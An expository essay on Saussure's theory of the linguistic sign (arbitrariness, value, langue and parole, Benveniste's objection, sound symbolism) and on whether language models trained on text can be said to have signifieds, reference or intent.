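# Saussure's signifier and signified, and whether language models represent meaning

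## Saussure's question and the question about models

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913) taught that a word is a sign made up of a signifier (the mental impression of a sound) and a signified (a concept), rather than a label on a thing. He held that each part is defined by its differences from the other signs in the same language. After his death, linguists, anthropologists and literary critics built structuralism on that idea. Computer models that learn words from their patterns of use now seem to put part of it into practice. But the simplest of these models receive only word forms, without concepts or perceptions of things. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such models relate signifiers to signifieds at all, and whether doing so would amount to representing meaning.

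### How the Course came about

Saussure became known at twenty for a treatise on the vowels of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages and many Asian ones. He published only about 600 pages in his lifetime, and they do not include his general theory of language. He developed that theory in a lecture course he had not wanted to give. Joseph (2022) recounts in *Saussure's dichotomies and the shapes of structuralist semiotics* that the course in general linguistics fell to Saussure after a colleague at the University of Geneva retired for health reasons in December 1906. He gave it three times between January 1907 and 1911, developing it considerably each time. He introduced the terms "signifier" and "signified" only in May 1911, in one of the last lectures.

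That same spring a student, Léopold Gautier, urged Saussure to publish. Gasparov (2017) reports in *Lost and not found* that Saussure said he had some notes but could no longer find them in his piles of paper. Saussure died in February 1913.

Two younger colleagues, Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye, then searched Saussure's papers for an outline. As they explain in the preface to his *Course in General Linguistics* (1959 in English), he had destroyed his lecture drafts as soon as he had used them. They relied instead on students' notebooks, started from the third course and attempted what they called a reconstruction. Sechehaye collated the notes, Bally drafted the text, and the book came out in 1916. The editors admitted that Saussure "probably would not have authorized the publication of these pages".

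So even an influential sentence in the *Course* may not be Saussure's. The book ends with the claim that the only true object of linguistics is the language system "considered in itself and for itself". Stawarska (2015) traces the history of this claim in *Strange Life of a Sentence*. The editors added it, and nothing in the students' notes or Saussure's papers supports it. Both editors later quoted it as his. The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev took it as the programme for his own formal theory, and the philosopher Paul Ricœur cited it as evidence that structuralism leaves no room for a speaking subject.

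Other famous lines are better documented. The claim that a language has only differences, "without positive terms", is in a student's notes for 4 July 1911, which appeared in English in Saussure's *Third Course of Lectures on General Linguistics* (1993).

Readers can now check much of the book in this way. Robert Godel published a study of the manuscript sources in 1957. Rudolf Engler's later critical edition divides the *Course* into 3,281 segments and prints the matching notes alongside. More of Saussure's own papers turned up in the 1990s, during renovations at the family's mansion in Geneva, and were published in 2002. Some scholars have since accused the editors of falsifying him. Gasparov thinks this is far too harsh, and points out that the papers are so fragmentary that they need the book to give them a shape. In the editors' favour, Sofia notes in *Problèmes philologiques posés par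 l'œuvre de Saussure* that their first draft tied each passage to its source and listed the relevant variants.

The ideas that bear on language models are fairly well supported, since the students' notes contain the attack on the naming view, the separation of the language from its use by individuals, and the principle of difference. The papers do change the emphasis, giving everyday speech, with its constant small innovations, a larger part than the *Course* does.

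### Against the list of names

Many people would describe a language as something like a list of names for things. In *Course in General Linguistics*, Saussure starts from this view and illustrates it with a drawing of a tree beside the Latin word *arbor* and one of a horse beside *equos*. On this view, knowing Latin means knowing which name goes with which thing.

Saussure has three objections to the view that language is a list of names for things. This view assumes that ready-made ideas exist before words. It doesn't specify whether a name is a physical sound or something in the mind. It also makes the link between a name and a thing seem very simple, which he thinks is wrong.

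The complaint about ready-made ideas matters most. In the lecture of 4 July 1911, Saussure compared thought without language to a shapeless nebula in which nothing is distinct. He argued from translation that if people had their ideas sorted out before they had words, the words of one language would match those of another exactly, and they don't. French *cher* ("dear") has no exact counterpart in German, which has *lieb* and *teuer*. These mismatches show that languages draw their boundaries in different places, but they don't show that thought without language is shapeless, since people might still have some distinct ideas before they have any words.

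Saussure agrees with the naming view that a linguistic unit has two sides, but not on what they are. For him, a sign joins a concept to the impression of a sound, and the horse in the field is no part of it. The *Course* blurs this point. It illustrates the mistaken theory with a drawing of a tree, then two pages later puts nearly the same drawing inside its diagram of the sign, where it is meant to stand for a concept. Joseph found only plain diagrams in the students' notes and attributes the tree to Bally. He is not surprised that so many readers, including linguists, have taken the signified to be an actual tree or a picture of one. An actual tree is a referent, the thing in the world that someone uses the word to pick out.

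### Langue and parole

Saussure also distinguishes *langue*, the language system that a community shares, from *parole*, the particular acts of speaking or writing that use it. He arrives at this distinction by following a conversation between two people, A and B. A concept in A's mind calls up the impression of a sound. A's brain sends an impulse to the vocal organs, and sound waves travel to B's ear. The order is reversed in B, where the sound calls up its impression and the impression calls up the concept.

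Langue is only the part of this circuit where an impression of sound meets a concept. It doesn't include the muscles that produce speech or the air that carries it. Someone listening to a conversation in an unknown language hears the sounds but can't connect them to concepts.

Langue is also social. Saussure compares it to a dictionary of which every member of the community has a copy, though no copy is quite complete and no one can revise it alone. Parole is individual and deliberate. It includes the combinations a speaker chooses to express a thought and the physical act of voicing them. Saussure compares langue to a symphony, which stays the same however many wrong notes the players hit. Joseph gives the example of a man whose childhood bedroom lay in the shadow of a frightening tree. The man may still shudder at trees, and this may affect what he says, but his reaction is not part of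 the language unless the community adopts it.

Langue and parole depend on each other. Nobody could understand an act of parole without langue, but parole comes first in time, because a child learns the language only by hearing a great deal of speech. What people say also changes langue over time. Saussure promised his students a linguistics of parole but died before he could teach it.

This dependence is the basis for the comparison with language models. A large collection of text is a record of parole by many people who each had something to say. A program that extracts the regularities these writers share appears to have made part of the move from parole to langue that a child makes. But the program has only the words, without the people and objects around a child who hears them.

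The program's words are also written, but a written form can serve as a signifier. Although Saussure considered writing a separate system of signs that exists only to represent speech, in November 1910 he agreed with the American linguist William Dwight Whitney that a language of visual signs would be essentially the same kind of thing as a spoken one, with visual images in place of acoustic ones. The signifier would still be an impression in a mind, not the ink on the page.

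### What the models are

The idea that we can learn about words from their surroundings is older than the machines that made it practical. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces it to the structural linguistics of the 1950s. Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that words which appear in similar contexts tend to have related meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

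A distributional model turns this into a procedure. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the contexts the word occurs in. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear near "cup", "hot" and "drink", so their vectors are close together.

A language model learns its vectors through prediction. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token enters the model as an index number, which doesn't preserve even its spelling. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. At the start of training, these probabilities are no better than chance.

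Suppose the text reads "she poured the tea into the" and the next token is "cup". If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. A probability of 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.7. The training program calculates how each of the model's internal numbers, its parameters, contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It then repeats the process an enormous number of times on other stretches of text. Some models learn by the same principle to fill in a hidden token in the middle of a passage instead of the next one.

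Meaning is not an explicit part of this training procedure. Nobody tells the model that tea is a drink or that cups hold liquid. If the model forms anything like a signified, it does so because that helps predict tokens.

The recipe describes a model trained only on text prediction, but the leading systems of 2026 are also trained in other ways. Their developers still rely on text prediction on a vast scale. They also train the systems on images, which the software converts into vectors and processes together with the text. They collect people's judgements of which answers are better and adjust the parameters to make such answers more likely. They also set tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and adjust the parameters according to whether the system succeeds.

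Arguments about one kind of system are often applied to the other, where some of them no longer hold. The argument that no learner could get meaning from form alone concerns the pure text predictor. It covers only part of the training of a 2026 system, and leaves open whether pictures, human judgements or the results of tasks supply what text could not. The claim that patterns of use are enough to yield signifieds also has to be tested on the pure text predictor, because any signifieds it has could only have come from those patterns. Experiments on older text-only models therefore remain useful, even though those models are far from the best available. Both kinds of system raise the questions of whether a signified, if there is one, belongs to the model or to the person reading its output, and whether the model's words are about anything.

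### Three things "represents meaning" can claim

Someone who says that a model represents meaning may be making any of three claims.

The most modest claim is that the model has signifieds. Something in the model would then function as a concept, separate from the word form and distinguished from neighbouring concepts roughly as the language distinguishes them. A model with the signified of "sofa" should treat "sofa" and "couch" as near equivalents despite their different spellings, and should distinguish both from "chair".

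Another claim is that the model has reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. When a model produces "Geneva", does the word refer to the city, or is it only related in the right ways to "Switzerland" and "Calvin"? Signifieds alone do not obviously settle this. Joseph notes that Saussure treated the things signs are about as external to the system of signs and outside his own competence.

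The most demanding claim is that the model has communicative intent, meaning that it is trying to convey something or bring something about with its words. Intent and reference don't always occur together. A recorded announcement at a railway station refers to a particular platform, but the intent belonged to the people who set up the system, not to the loudspeaker. A traveller who speaks none of the local language and points at a loaf has intent but no shared signifier to express it.

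For Saussure, the signified belongs to langue, the intention to say something belongs to parole, and the referent lies outside the sign. An experiment that found signifieds in a language model would therefore be evidence for the most modest claim about meaning, that the model represents signifieds. Claims about reference or intent would need further argument.

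## Signifier, signified and the arbitrary bond between them

In the first chapter of Part One of the *Course*, Saussure initially calls the signified the "concept" and the signifier the "sound-image", and places both in the mind. As evidence that the sound-image isn't a physical sound, he points out that people can talk to themselves, or go through a poem in their heads, without moving their lips or tongue.

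The signifier and the signified bring each other to mind, as in the conversation between A and B. For example, the Latin word *arbor* brings to mind the concept of a tree, and vice versa.

Saussure then changes his terms, because people tend to use "sign" for the sound-image alone. They call *arbor* a sign and forget that it is one only because it carries the concept "tree". So he keeps "sign" for the whole and renames the parts "signifier" and "signified". The French terms, *signifiant* and *signifié*, are participles of the same verb, so each brings the other to mind. Joseph sees a further reason for the change. The older terms suggest items with a content of their own, as if speakers kept a stock of phonetic transcriptions in their heads, and that picture clashes with Saussure's principle of difference.

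Spoken signifiers also unfold in time, so their parts form a line. Saussure complains that linguists had neglected to state this because it was so obvious. A ship can fly several signal flags at once, but a speaker has to produce one sound after another. Saussure argues that stress is not an exception, even though a stressed syllable seems to put two things at the same point. He treats the syllable and its accent as a single act of the voice, which contrasts with what comes before and after. He ranks linearity as high as arbitrariness, since the way words combine depends on it. But it holds only for signifiers that people hear, because signers of a sign language can use both hands and the face at the same time.

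### The signified is not the thing

The word "unicorn" shows the difference between the signified and the referent. There are no unicorns, so the word has no referent. But it still has a signified, since English speakers agree on how to use the word and would correct a child who used it for an animal with two horns.

The German logician Gottlob Frege drew a related distinction in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but it took astronomy to establish that the morning star is the evening star. If an expression's meaning were only what it refers to, that statement would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star". Frege concluded that the expressions differ in sense, the way each presents its referent. One presents Venus as a bright body seen before sunrise, the other as one seen after sunset. He also allowed that a name from fiction,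 such as "Odysseus", could have a sense without referring to anyone.

In Saussure's theory, likewise, Venus is one referent with two signifiers and two signifieds. Nobody could learn from the English language alone that both expressions refer to the same planet. Still, a signified is not quite a Fregean sense. A sense is supposed to determine what an expression refers to, if it refers to anything, while a signified gets its boundaries from the other signifieds in the language. Frege also thought that speakers of different languages can grasp the same sense, whereas a signified belongs to one language. Finally, Saussure held that signifieds are in the mind, and Frege denied this of senses.

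The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) made the thing itself part of the sign relation. Zangari and Picca (2026), in *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation*, summarise his three elements: the sign's material form, the object it stands for, and the interpretant, which is the meaning that arises in someone who takes the form to stand for the object. They illustrate this with "Venus", which is a planet to an astronomer, a goddess to a classicist and a symbol to an astrologer. A sailor and a poet who hear "the evening star" may form quite different interpretants, even though they share the English signified. Peirce also allowed imaginary objects, so for him "unicorn" has an object even though it has no referent in the world.

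Zangari and Picca use this scheme to compare texts by people with texts by language models. They hide a word such as "Venus" wherever it occurs and take the vectors that a separate model computes for the gaps. These vectors represent the meaning that the text gives the word. They do the same for related items, such as "Sun", and treat the results as the references. But these references are mentions in a text, and the calculation doesn't involve the Sun itself.

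Arguments about language models can easily confuse the signified with the referent. A text-only model has never seen a tree or tasted coffee, and a common complaint is that it therefore has signifiers without signifieds. The model does lack that experience, but trees and coffee are referents, so the complaint is about reference.

People have signifieds for things they have never encountered. Joseph points out that someone who has never seen or heard a cat can still understand and use "meow". A critic can fairly reply that this person has heard other animals, and that anyone who understands "unicorn" has seen horses and horns, or at least pictures of them. The examples don't show that a learner could acquire a whole vocabulary without perceiving anything, but they do show that someone can have a signified without having encountered a referent. To infer a missing signified from a missing referent,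 the critic needs a further premise, perhaps that signifieds must rest on perception somewhere, or that only a mind can have them.

### What "arbitrary" means

Saussure's first principle is that the bond between signifier and signified is arbitrary. Nothing about the idea of a sister connects it to the sounds of French *soeur*, and any other sequence of sounds would have done as well. He takes the existence of different languages as proof, since an ox is *boeuf* in French and *Ochs* in German.

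Saussure calls the signifier arbitrary because it is unmotivated, meaning that it has no natural connection to its signified. He doesn't mean that speakers can choose their signifiers. He contrasts the signifier with a symbol such as the scales of justice, which a chariot couldn't replace because scales have some likeness to the weighing of a case. Even expressive behaviour may depend on convention, as when a subject greets the Chinese emperor by bowing to the ground nine times. The bow may be a natural expression of respect, but a rule fixes the number of bows, and people are obliged to perform them by that rule rather than by the gesture's expressiveness.

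Saussure answers the obvious objection to arbitrariness, onomatopoeia, by arguing that such words are few and their imitations partly conventional. A dog's bark is "bow-wow" in English and *ouaoua* in French. Sound change can also remove the resemblance, as in French *pigeon*, which comes from Latin *pipio*, an imitation of the bird's call. Other words sound expressive only by accident. French speakers may hear a crack in *fouet* ("whip"), but the word comes from *fagus*, Latin for "beech tree". He treats interjections in the same way. A cry of pain is *aïe* in French and "ouch" in English, and many interjections, such as *diable!*, began as ordinary words.

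Joseph reports that Bally supplied the example of the whip, and that Saussure had instead used Latin *pluit* ("it rains"), in which some people hear a drop of water. Saussure also noticed, in the last paper he published, in 1912, that the rare diphthongs *ai* and *au* turn up in a group of old Indo-European words for infirmities, such as the forms behind Latin *caecus* ("blind") and *claudus* ("lame"). On Joseph's reading, he thought that some speakers had sensed a fit between the bent vowel and the idea of deviation, and had favoured words that showed it. Speakers who sensed nothing could use the same words equally well. So a resemblance may help a word to catch on without being part of what makes it work as a sign.

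### Benveniste's objection

In 1939 the French linguist Émile Benveniste argued that Saussure had contradicted his own definition of the sign. That definition includes a concept and a sound-image but excludes the thing the sign refers to. Yet Saussure illustrated arbitrariness with the French *boeuf* and the German *Ochs*. The two words show that names are arbitrary only if both refer to the same animal, so his argument depends on the referent he had excluded.

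Benveniste thought the bond looks necessary once the animal is left out. French children learn the concept and the sound together, and from then on each evokes the other. In the translation quoted in First Things' *Arbitrary sign?*, he wrote that the mind contains no "empty forms, concepts without names". For him, the only arbitrary thing is that this sign, and not another, applies to this piece of reality. He compared Saussure's reasoning to calling mourning arbitrary because Europeans wear black for it and the Chinese wear white, which an observer on a distant star might say but a mourner wouldn't.

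The article began a dispute that ran until 1949, mostly in the Copenhagen journal *Acta Linguistica*, according to *První debata o arbitrárnosti jazykového znaku*, a Czech history of the debate.

Benveniste is right about Saussure's ox example. Joseph finds the same mistake, and notes that it contradicts what the *Course* later says about value. French and German need not share a signified here, because *boeuf* also covers the meat, which German calls *Rindfleisch*.

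But a bond can be necessary, in that nobody who has learned it can break it, and still be arbitrary, in that it has no natural basis. Saussure himself says that the community holds speakers to the signs they inherit. He could also make his case without mentioning the animal. He observes that many French speakers pronounce *r* with the tip of the tongue and others with the back, and that this does no harm because the sound remains distinct from every other French sound. The same reasoning applies to whole words. If all French speakers replaced the sounds of *boeuf* with a sequence that no other French word uses, the new form could take the old one's place in the language without anyone having to rethink anything. Benveniste might answer that this would be a new sign, but it would have the same relations to neighbouring signs as the old one, which is enough to show that those particular sounds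 were not needed.

His objection therefore corrects Saussure's proof but does not refute the principle. It also shows how hard it is to discuss signifieds without bringing in referents, even for Saussure, who separated the two.

### How much sound symbolism there is

Saussure's claim that imitative words are few has held up less well, since sound-symbolic words are hardly marginal in some languages. *Korean Mothers Attune the Frequency and Acoustic Saliency of Sound Symbolic Words* points out that Korean, Japanese and most languages of sub-Saharan Africa have a distinct class of them. These words depict noises and other sensations, as well as states of feeling and ways of moving.

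In a 2016 study, Damián Blasi and colleagues looked for a subtler effect in ordinary vocabulary, comparing basic word lists of up to 100 items each from nearly two-thirds of the world's languages. They found many cases, across unrelated language families, in which a sound is more or less common in words for a given meaning than in other words. Words for "nose" are more likely to contain *n*, for example, and words for "skin" are less likely to contain *m*. These are only tendencies, and *The sound of swearing*, a study of profanity that draws on this work, stresses that many languages have a word for "nose" without an *n*.

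The best-known experiments use invented words. Most people who are shown a rounded shape and a spiky one call the rounded one "bouba" and the spiky one "kiki". The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler first demonstrated the effect with "baluba" and "takete". Critics have since suspected that the shapes of the letters cause it, because *b* and *o* are round and *k* and *i* are spiky.

Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, tested this online with 917 speakers of 25 languages, which came from nine families and used ten scripts. They found strong evidence for the effect overall. Speakers of languages written in the Roman alphabet were only marginally more likely to show it, and it was no stronger where the local script gave "bouba" rounder letters than "kiki". An earlier study had found the effect among the Himba of Namibia, some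 of whom cannot read. Ćwiek and colleagues also cite an analysis of 13 experiments in which 89% of responses fitted the pattern. However, speakers of Syuba in Nepal and Hunjara in Papua New Guinea didn't show the effect, possibly because the invented words contain sounds or combinations that their languages don't allow.

Nobody is sure what causes the effect. *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma by rooting iconic sound symbolism* traces it to physical properties of round and spiky objects. If that's right, people are drawing on what they know about objects, and the signifier has a weak natural link to the world.

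Something similar happens with real words. In *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, Hayakawa and Marian (2023) played 45 pairs of opposites in nine foreign languages to people who spoke only English. The listeners matched the words in each pair to their meanings better than chance in every language. Spanish speakers later did so too.

In *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning*, nearly 1,500 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States learned invented names for pictures. They recognised more of the names that fitted the bouba–kiki pattern than of those that went against it, but the difference was small by the usual conventions, ranging from 0.18 to 0.31 standard deviations.

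The task also matters, because choosing correctly between two opposites takes only one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, while picking out one word's meaning from a vocabulary of 20,000 takes about 14. Hayakawa and Marian's listeners did better than chance, but even a perfect score would have required only one of those 14 bits. Someone who hears *Ochs* for the first time may have a slightly better than even chance of telling whether it means something large or something small, but they won't be able to work out that it means "ox".

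Much of Saussure's principle therefore survives. Sound can influence the choice of words, and in some languages it clearly does so for a large class of words. But for most words, a learner still has to be told, or work out from use, which signified goes with the signifier.

Researchers have also tried the bouba–kiki test on models that connect text with pictures. In 2023, Morris Alper and Hadar Averbuch-Elor reported strong evidence of the effect in *Kiki or Bouba?*, using the image generator Stable Diffusion and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. A year later, Tessa Verhoef and colleagues compared four such models in *What does Kiki look like?* and found no conclusive evidence of it. The models in both studies processed written words, not sounds. If a model does associate "kiki" with spiky shapes, it may have picked up a pattern in existing vocabulary, since English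 nouns for round objects, such as "balloon" and "hoop", tend to contain different sounds from those for spiky ones, such as "cactus" and "fork".

### Arabic roots and relative motivation

Abdelwahab (2026), in *The No-Meaning Falsity*, argues from the structure of words that the arbitrary sign is impossible in Classical Arabic. Most Arabic words combine a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern that supplies the vowels and sometimes further consonants. The root *k-t-b* has to do with writing, and different patterns turn it into "book" or "writer". Abdelwahab's example is *k-l-b*, which gives *kalb* ("dog") and also words for craving something and for clutches. The English words "dog", "crave" and "clutch" have no such shared root.

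Saussure would have called this relative motivation. French *dix-neuf* ("nineteen") combines *dix* ("ten") and *neuf* ("nine"), while *vingt* ("twenty") can't be broken down this way. *Poirier* ("pear tree") contains the word for a pear and shares its ending with the names of other fruit trees, but *chêne* ("oak") has no such parts. He taught that every language has some motivated signs and that languages differ greatly in how many. Joseph thinks that readers have badly neglected this part of the theory. He adds that *dix-neuf* is still arbitrary in the end, because *dix* and *neuf* are. *Kalb* is arbitrary too, because its root connects it with other Arabic words but doesn't connect the sounds *k*, *l* and *b* with dogs.

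Abdelwahab therefore extends the argument to the roots themselves, relying on a conjecture by the medieval grammarian Ibn Jinni that roots made of the same consonants in different orders share a broad area of meaning. For instance, all the orders of *k*, *l* and *m* that Arabic uses are supposed to have something to do with strength or intensity. Abdelwahab calls a basic sign absolutely arbitrary if no systematic rule determines its meaning from its form, or even narrows the meaning down. If Saussure's principle says that every basic sign in every language is arbitrary in this sense, a single root that follows such a rule refutes it.

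The logic is sound, but both premises are weak. As Abdelwahab acknowledges, Arabic grammarians disagree about Ibn Jinni's conjecture. "Strength or intensity" is also broad enough to fit many words. A proper test would mix reorderings of one root with randomly chosen roots, and ask judges who didn't know which were which to rate how close the meanings are. Saussure also allowed for exceptions. He accepted that some words are onomatopoeic, but argued that they are too few and too conventional to matter.

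Abdelwahab's proposal for measuring relative motivation is more useful. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A word is relatively motivated to the extent that the rules of its language allow a shorter description of it. Someone who knows how French builds its numbers can describe *dix-neuf* as "ten, then nine", but has to list the sounds of *vingt*. By that measure, the core vocabulary of Arabic would be considerably more motivated than that of English. This difference lies in how signs relate to other signs, which is where Saussure had located relative motivation.

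### What could be a signifier in a language model

The written words in a model's output are signifiers for the people who read them. Inside the model, the signifier could be the token, its index number, or the vector that the model looks up for that number as its first step.

Saussure would not have ruled any of them out because of its material. He calls the signifier "incorporeal" and compares it to a coin, whose worth doesn't come from its metal. The same person may write the letter *t* in several ways, and all that matters is that nobody mistakes it for an *l* or a *d*. It makes no difference whether the writer uses a pen or a chisel.

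Tokens, however, don't match signifiers one to one. For Saussure, a linguistic unit is a stretch of speech that corresponds to a concept. The software that divides text into tokens relies instead on how often sequences of characters occur, so it may split a signifier into several tokens. GPT-3, for example, has the fragment "u" as a token in the middle of "linguistics". A signifier may also correspond to any one of several tokens. Many models have different tokens for "tree", "Tree" and "tree" with a space in front, although to a reader these are one signifier, just as a *t* is the same letter however it is written.

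The index number is entirely arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle the numbers of the whole vocabulary before training and get an equally good model, as long as the new numbering was used throughout. Like Saussure's signifiers, the numbers only have to differ from one another. But spoken signifiers can also resemble one another in ways that help to organise the vocabulary. A French speaker can hear that *enseignement* ("teaching") begins like *enseigner* ("to teach") and ends like *armement* ("armament"). If "teach" and "teaching" are separate tokens, their numbers are no more alike than any other two, so the model has to learn the connection from how people use the words.

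A listener learns the order of sounds from when they arrive. The usual kind of language model processes all the tokens of a passage together, so its designers generally supply information about each token's position. The model produces tokens one after another only when it generates text.

The first vector is the closest thing to Saussure's impression in the mind, because it is the form in which a token enters the model's calculations. Before training, it typically consists of random numbers that only distinguish one token from another. Training adjusts it along with the rest of the model. Afterward, if "sofa" and "couch" are each single tokens, their first vectors will usually be much closer together than their spellings would suggest. Each vector still identifies its token, but it also carries information about how people use the word. A researcher who treated the first vectors as pure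 form and looked for signifieds only deeper in the model would therefore miss some of the evidence.

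## How a word's meaning depends on the other words of its language

In the chapter of the *Course* on linguistic value, Saussure calls it "grossly misleading" to treat a sign as simply the union of a certain sound (the signifier) with a certain concept (the signified). This would isolate the sign from its language and imply that the language could be built by collecting signs one at a time. He thinks linguists have to start from the whole language and find its signs by analysis.

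### Thought and sound

The chapter begins by comparing thought without language to a shapeless nebula. Saussure says that sound without language is a shapeless mass too. A voice can slide from "ee" to "ah", for example, without crossing a natural border. A language divides the two masses together, so that each division produces a stretch of sound and a portion of thought. He compares this to air above a sheet of water. When the air pressure changes, the surface breaks into waves that didn't exist before in either the air or the water.

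He also compares a language to a sheet of paper, with thought on the front and sound on the back. Just as nobody can cut the front without cutting the back, nobody can separate sound from thought in a language, except as an abstraction. The comparison shows arbitrariness less well, because each spot on the front of a real sheet has a fixed spot behind it, whereas any stretch of sound could have gone with any portion of thought.

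Saussure's theory of value depends on the arbitrariness of the sign. If a sound were naturally linked to an idea, something outside the language would fix part of the sign's value. Since there is no such link, only usage and general acceptance can fix it.

Saussure taught this material in a different order. On 30 June 1911 he explained value by comparing words with one another. He turned to the shapeless masses only on 4 July, and said he could have chosen a different starting point. The order matters because the claim about thought before language is the hardest part of the theory to support, and someone who rejects it can still accept that words limit one another's meanings.

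### The coin and the knight

In Saussure's terms, signification is the pairing of a signifier with its signified in a single sign. A sign's value comes from its differences from the other signs in its language. If someone cuts a sheet of paper into pieces, signification is like the relation between the front and back of one piece, and value is like the relation between that piece and the others.

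Money involves both kinds of relation. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, a person has to know both how much it buys of something different, such as bread, and how it compares with a one-franc piece or a dollar. Someone who knew only that it equals five one-franc pieces would not know how much bread any of them could buy. Likewise, a speaker can exchange a word for an idea and compare it with other words.

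Saussure may have picked up the economic idea of value as a student. In *Saussure's Value(s)*, Joseph (2014) points to Henri Dameth, who taught political economy in Geneva's law faculty while Saussure was attending courses there. Dameth defined value as the power of services to command one another in exchange. Joseph also explains that the comparison with money is limited because economics deals with objects as well as concepts. The *Course* says that the value of a plot of land depends partly on what the land brings in, but the value of a word has no comparable basis.

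Saussure compares language to chess. If a knight goes missing during a game, the players can replace it with any object, even one that looks nothing like a knight, provided they give it the same value. Saussure concludes that in systems of this kind, identity and value blend. Joseph identifies the knight's value with the moves it can make. On that reading, a bottle cap that the players move as a knight is a knight for the rest of the game.

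### Sheep, fear and rent

Saussure thinks that "sheep" and its French counterpart, *mouton*, can share a signification and still differ in value. Speakers of the two languages may use the words in the same way when looking at a flock. But French speakers also call the meat on the table *mouton*, while English has a separate word for it, "mutton", which limits the value of "sheep".

Joseph objects that this example returns to treating words as names for things, since it relies on the difference between an animal and a dish. Saussure had made a similar slip with the ox. Saussure could have avoided it here by comparing how the two words combine with others, since English speakers talk of "roast mutton" but not normally of "roast sheep".

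Saussure's three French verbs for fear are a better example. *Redouter* means "to dread", *craindre* "to fear" and *avoir peur* "to be afraid", and nobody could show the difference by pointing. If *redouter* didn't exist, he says, all its content would go to its competitors. Only the neighbouring verbs would have to change. If every word depended equally on every other, each new word would alter the whole vocabulary. The same difficulty arises for distributional models.

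A neighbouring word can also add to a word's meaning. French *décrépit*, used of a worn-out old man, comes from Latin *decrepitus*. *Décrépi*, used of a wall that has lost its plaster, comes from a different Latin word, *crispus*. Once the two French words sounded alike, speakers began to connect their meanings.

French speakers use *louer* both for paying rent on a house and for receiving it, while German has *mieten* for the tenant's side and *vermieten* for the landlord's. Saussure uses this mismatch, like the one between *cher* and its German counterparts, to argue that words don't stand for ready-made concepts. But a French landlord still distinguishes paying rent from receiving it, and can explain which one he means.

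Grammar works the same way. Sanskrit has a form, the dual, for exactly two things, so its plural begins at three, while the French plural begins at two. Saussure says the two plurals usually have the same signification, but a French speaker can use the plural for "my eyes" and a Sanskrit speaker can't.

### Tree, wood and forest

In 1943 the Danish linguist Hjelmslev, who built his own formal theory on the *Course*, gave a well-known illustration of these mismatches. He put the Danish, German and French words for trees, wood and forests side by side and drew the boundaries between them. He also compared colour words in Welsh and English. Welsh *glas* traditionally covers blue and parts of what English speakers call green and grey.

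In *Hjelmslev, a forerunner of the semantic maps method in linguistic typology?*, Cigana and Polis (2023) explain that Hjelmslev aimed to distinguish form from substance. The substance is whatever the words divide up, and the form is the set of boundaries a particular language draws in it. He thought linguists could compare languages only by their boundaries, because no word means anything apart from its place in its own language.

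The example is now better known in a version by the linguist Martin Haspelmath, which includes Spanish. *Hjelmslev as a 'Forerunner' of the Semantic Map Method in Linguistic Typology* (Cigana, Georgakopoulos and Polis, 2018) presents it as follows.

| Meaning | Danish | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree | *træ* | *Baum* | *arbre* | *árbol* |
| wood as a material | *træ* | *Holz* | *bois* | *madera* |
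| firewood | *træ* | *Holz* | *bois* | *leña* |
| small forest | *skov* | *Wald* | *bois* | *bosque* |
| large forest | *skov* | *Wald* | *forêt* | *selva* |

A Dane can use *træ* for an oak and for the planks made from it, while a German uses *Baum* for the tree and *Holz* for the planks. A French speaker can use *bois* for planks and for a small forest, but a German needs *Holz* for the planks and *Wald* for the forest. The boundary between *bois* and *forêt* is less sharp than it looks in the table, because speakers sometimes use *bois* for a large forest or *forêt* for a small one. Italian has separate words for the two senses of *bois*. In a passage that Withalm (2008) quotes, the semiotician Umberto Eco notes that *legno* is the material, *bosco* the smaller forest and *foresta* the larger.

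Haspelmath drew the opposite conclusion to Hjelmslev, arguing that the example supports "universalism of meaning". Every word in the table covers an unbroken run of rows. For example, no word means both "tree" and "large forest" without also meaning the things in between. Haspelmath argued that languages could easily have differed so much that nobody could arrange the meanings in this way.

Cigana and Polis reply that he has changed the example. The rows of his table are concepts defined in English, which he treats as the same for everyone. The table also lines up the boundaries of the Danish words with those of the German ones, although they don't line up in Hjelmslev's own diagram.

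Four related European languages are too small a sample to settle the matter. Hjelmslev's point that languages draw different boundaries holds in either version, but Haspelmath's counts slightly against the idea that languages divide up something entirely shapeless. If what they divide had no structure of its own, there would be no reason for words in different languages to cover neighbouring meanings.

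### "Differences without positive terms"

Saussure says that a language has "only differences without positive terms", because neither its signifieds nor its signifiers existed before the system that distinguishes them. Usually, a difference holds between two things that exist independently of it, as when one person is taller than another because each already has a height.

Saussure gives an example from Czech. *Žena* means "woman", and the genitive plural, "of women", is *žen*. Nothing in *žen* marks it as a genitive plural. It has lost the final vowel it once had, but it works as well as before because it still differs from *žena*. He thinks concepts also depend on their differences from one another. According to the lecture notes, he held that the idea of a future exists "more or less", depending on how clearly the signs of a language set the future apart from the rest.

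People often quote the phrase about differences without the qualification that follows it. Saussure says that everything in a language is negative only if we consider the signified and the signifier separately. Their combination is "a positive fact", the only kind of fact a language has. The sounds of "father" and "mother" differ, and so do the two ideas, but he calls the two whole signs distinct rather than different, and the relation between them opposition.

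The student's notes for 4 July also include the qualification, in more cautious words. Matching a difference between ideas with a difference between signs gives Saussure "something looking like positive terms".

### Strong and weak readings

Saussure's theory of value has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a signified is only its place among the other signifieds. On the weak reading, value is one element of signification, and a sign must also be exchangeable for something of a different kind, as a coin can be exchanged for bread.

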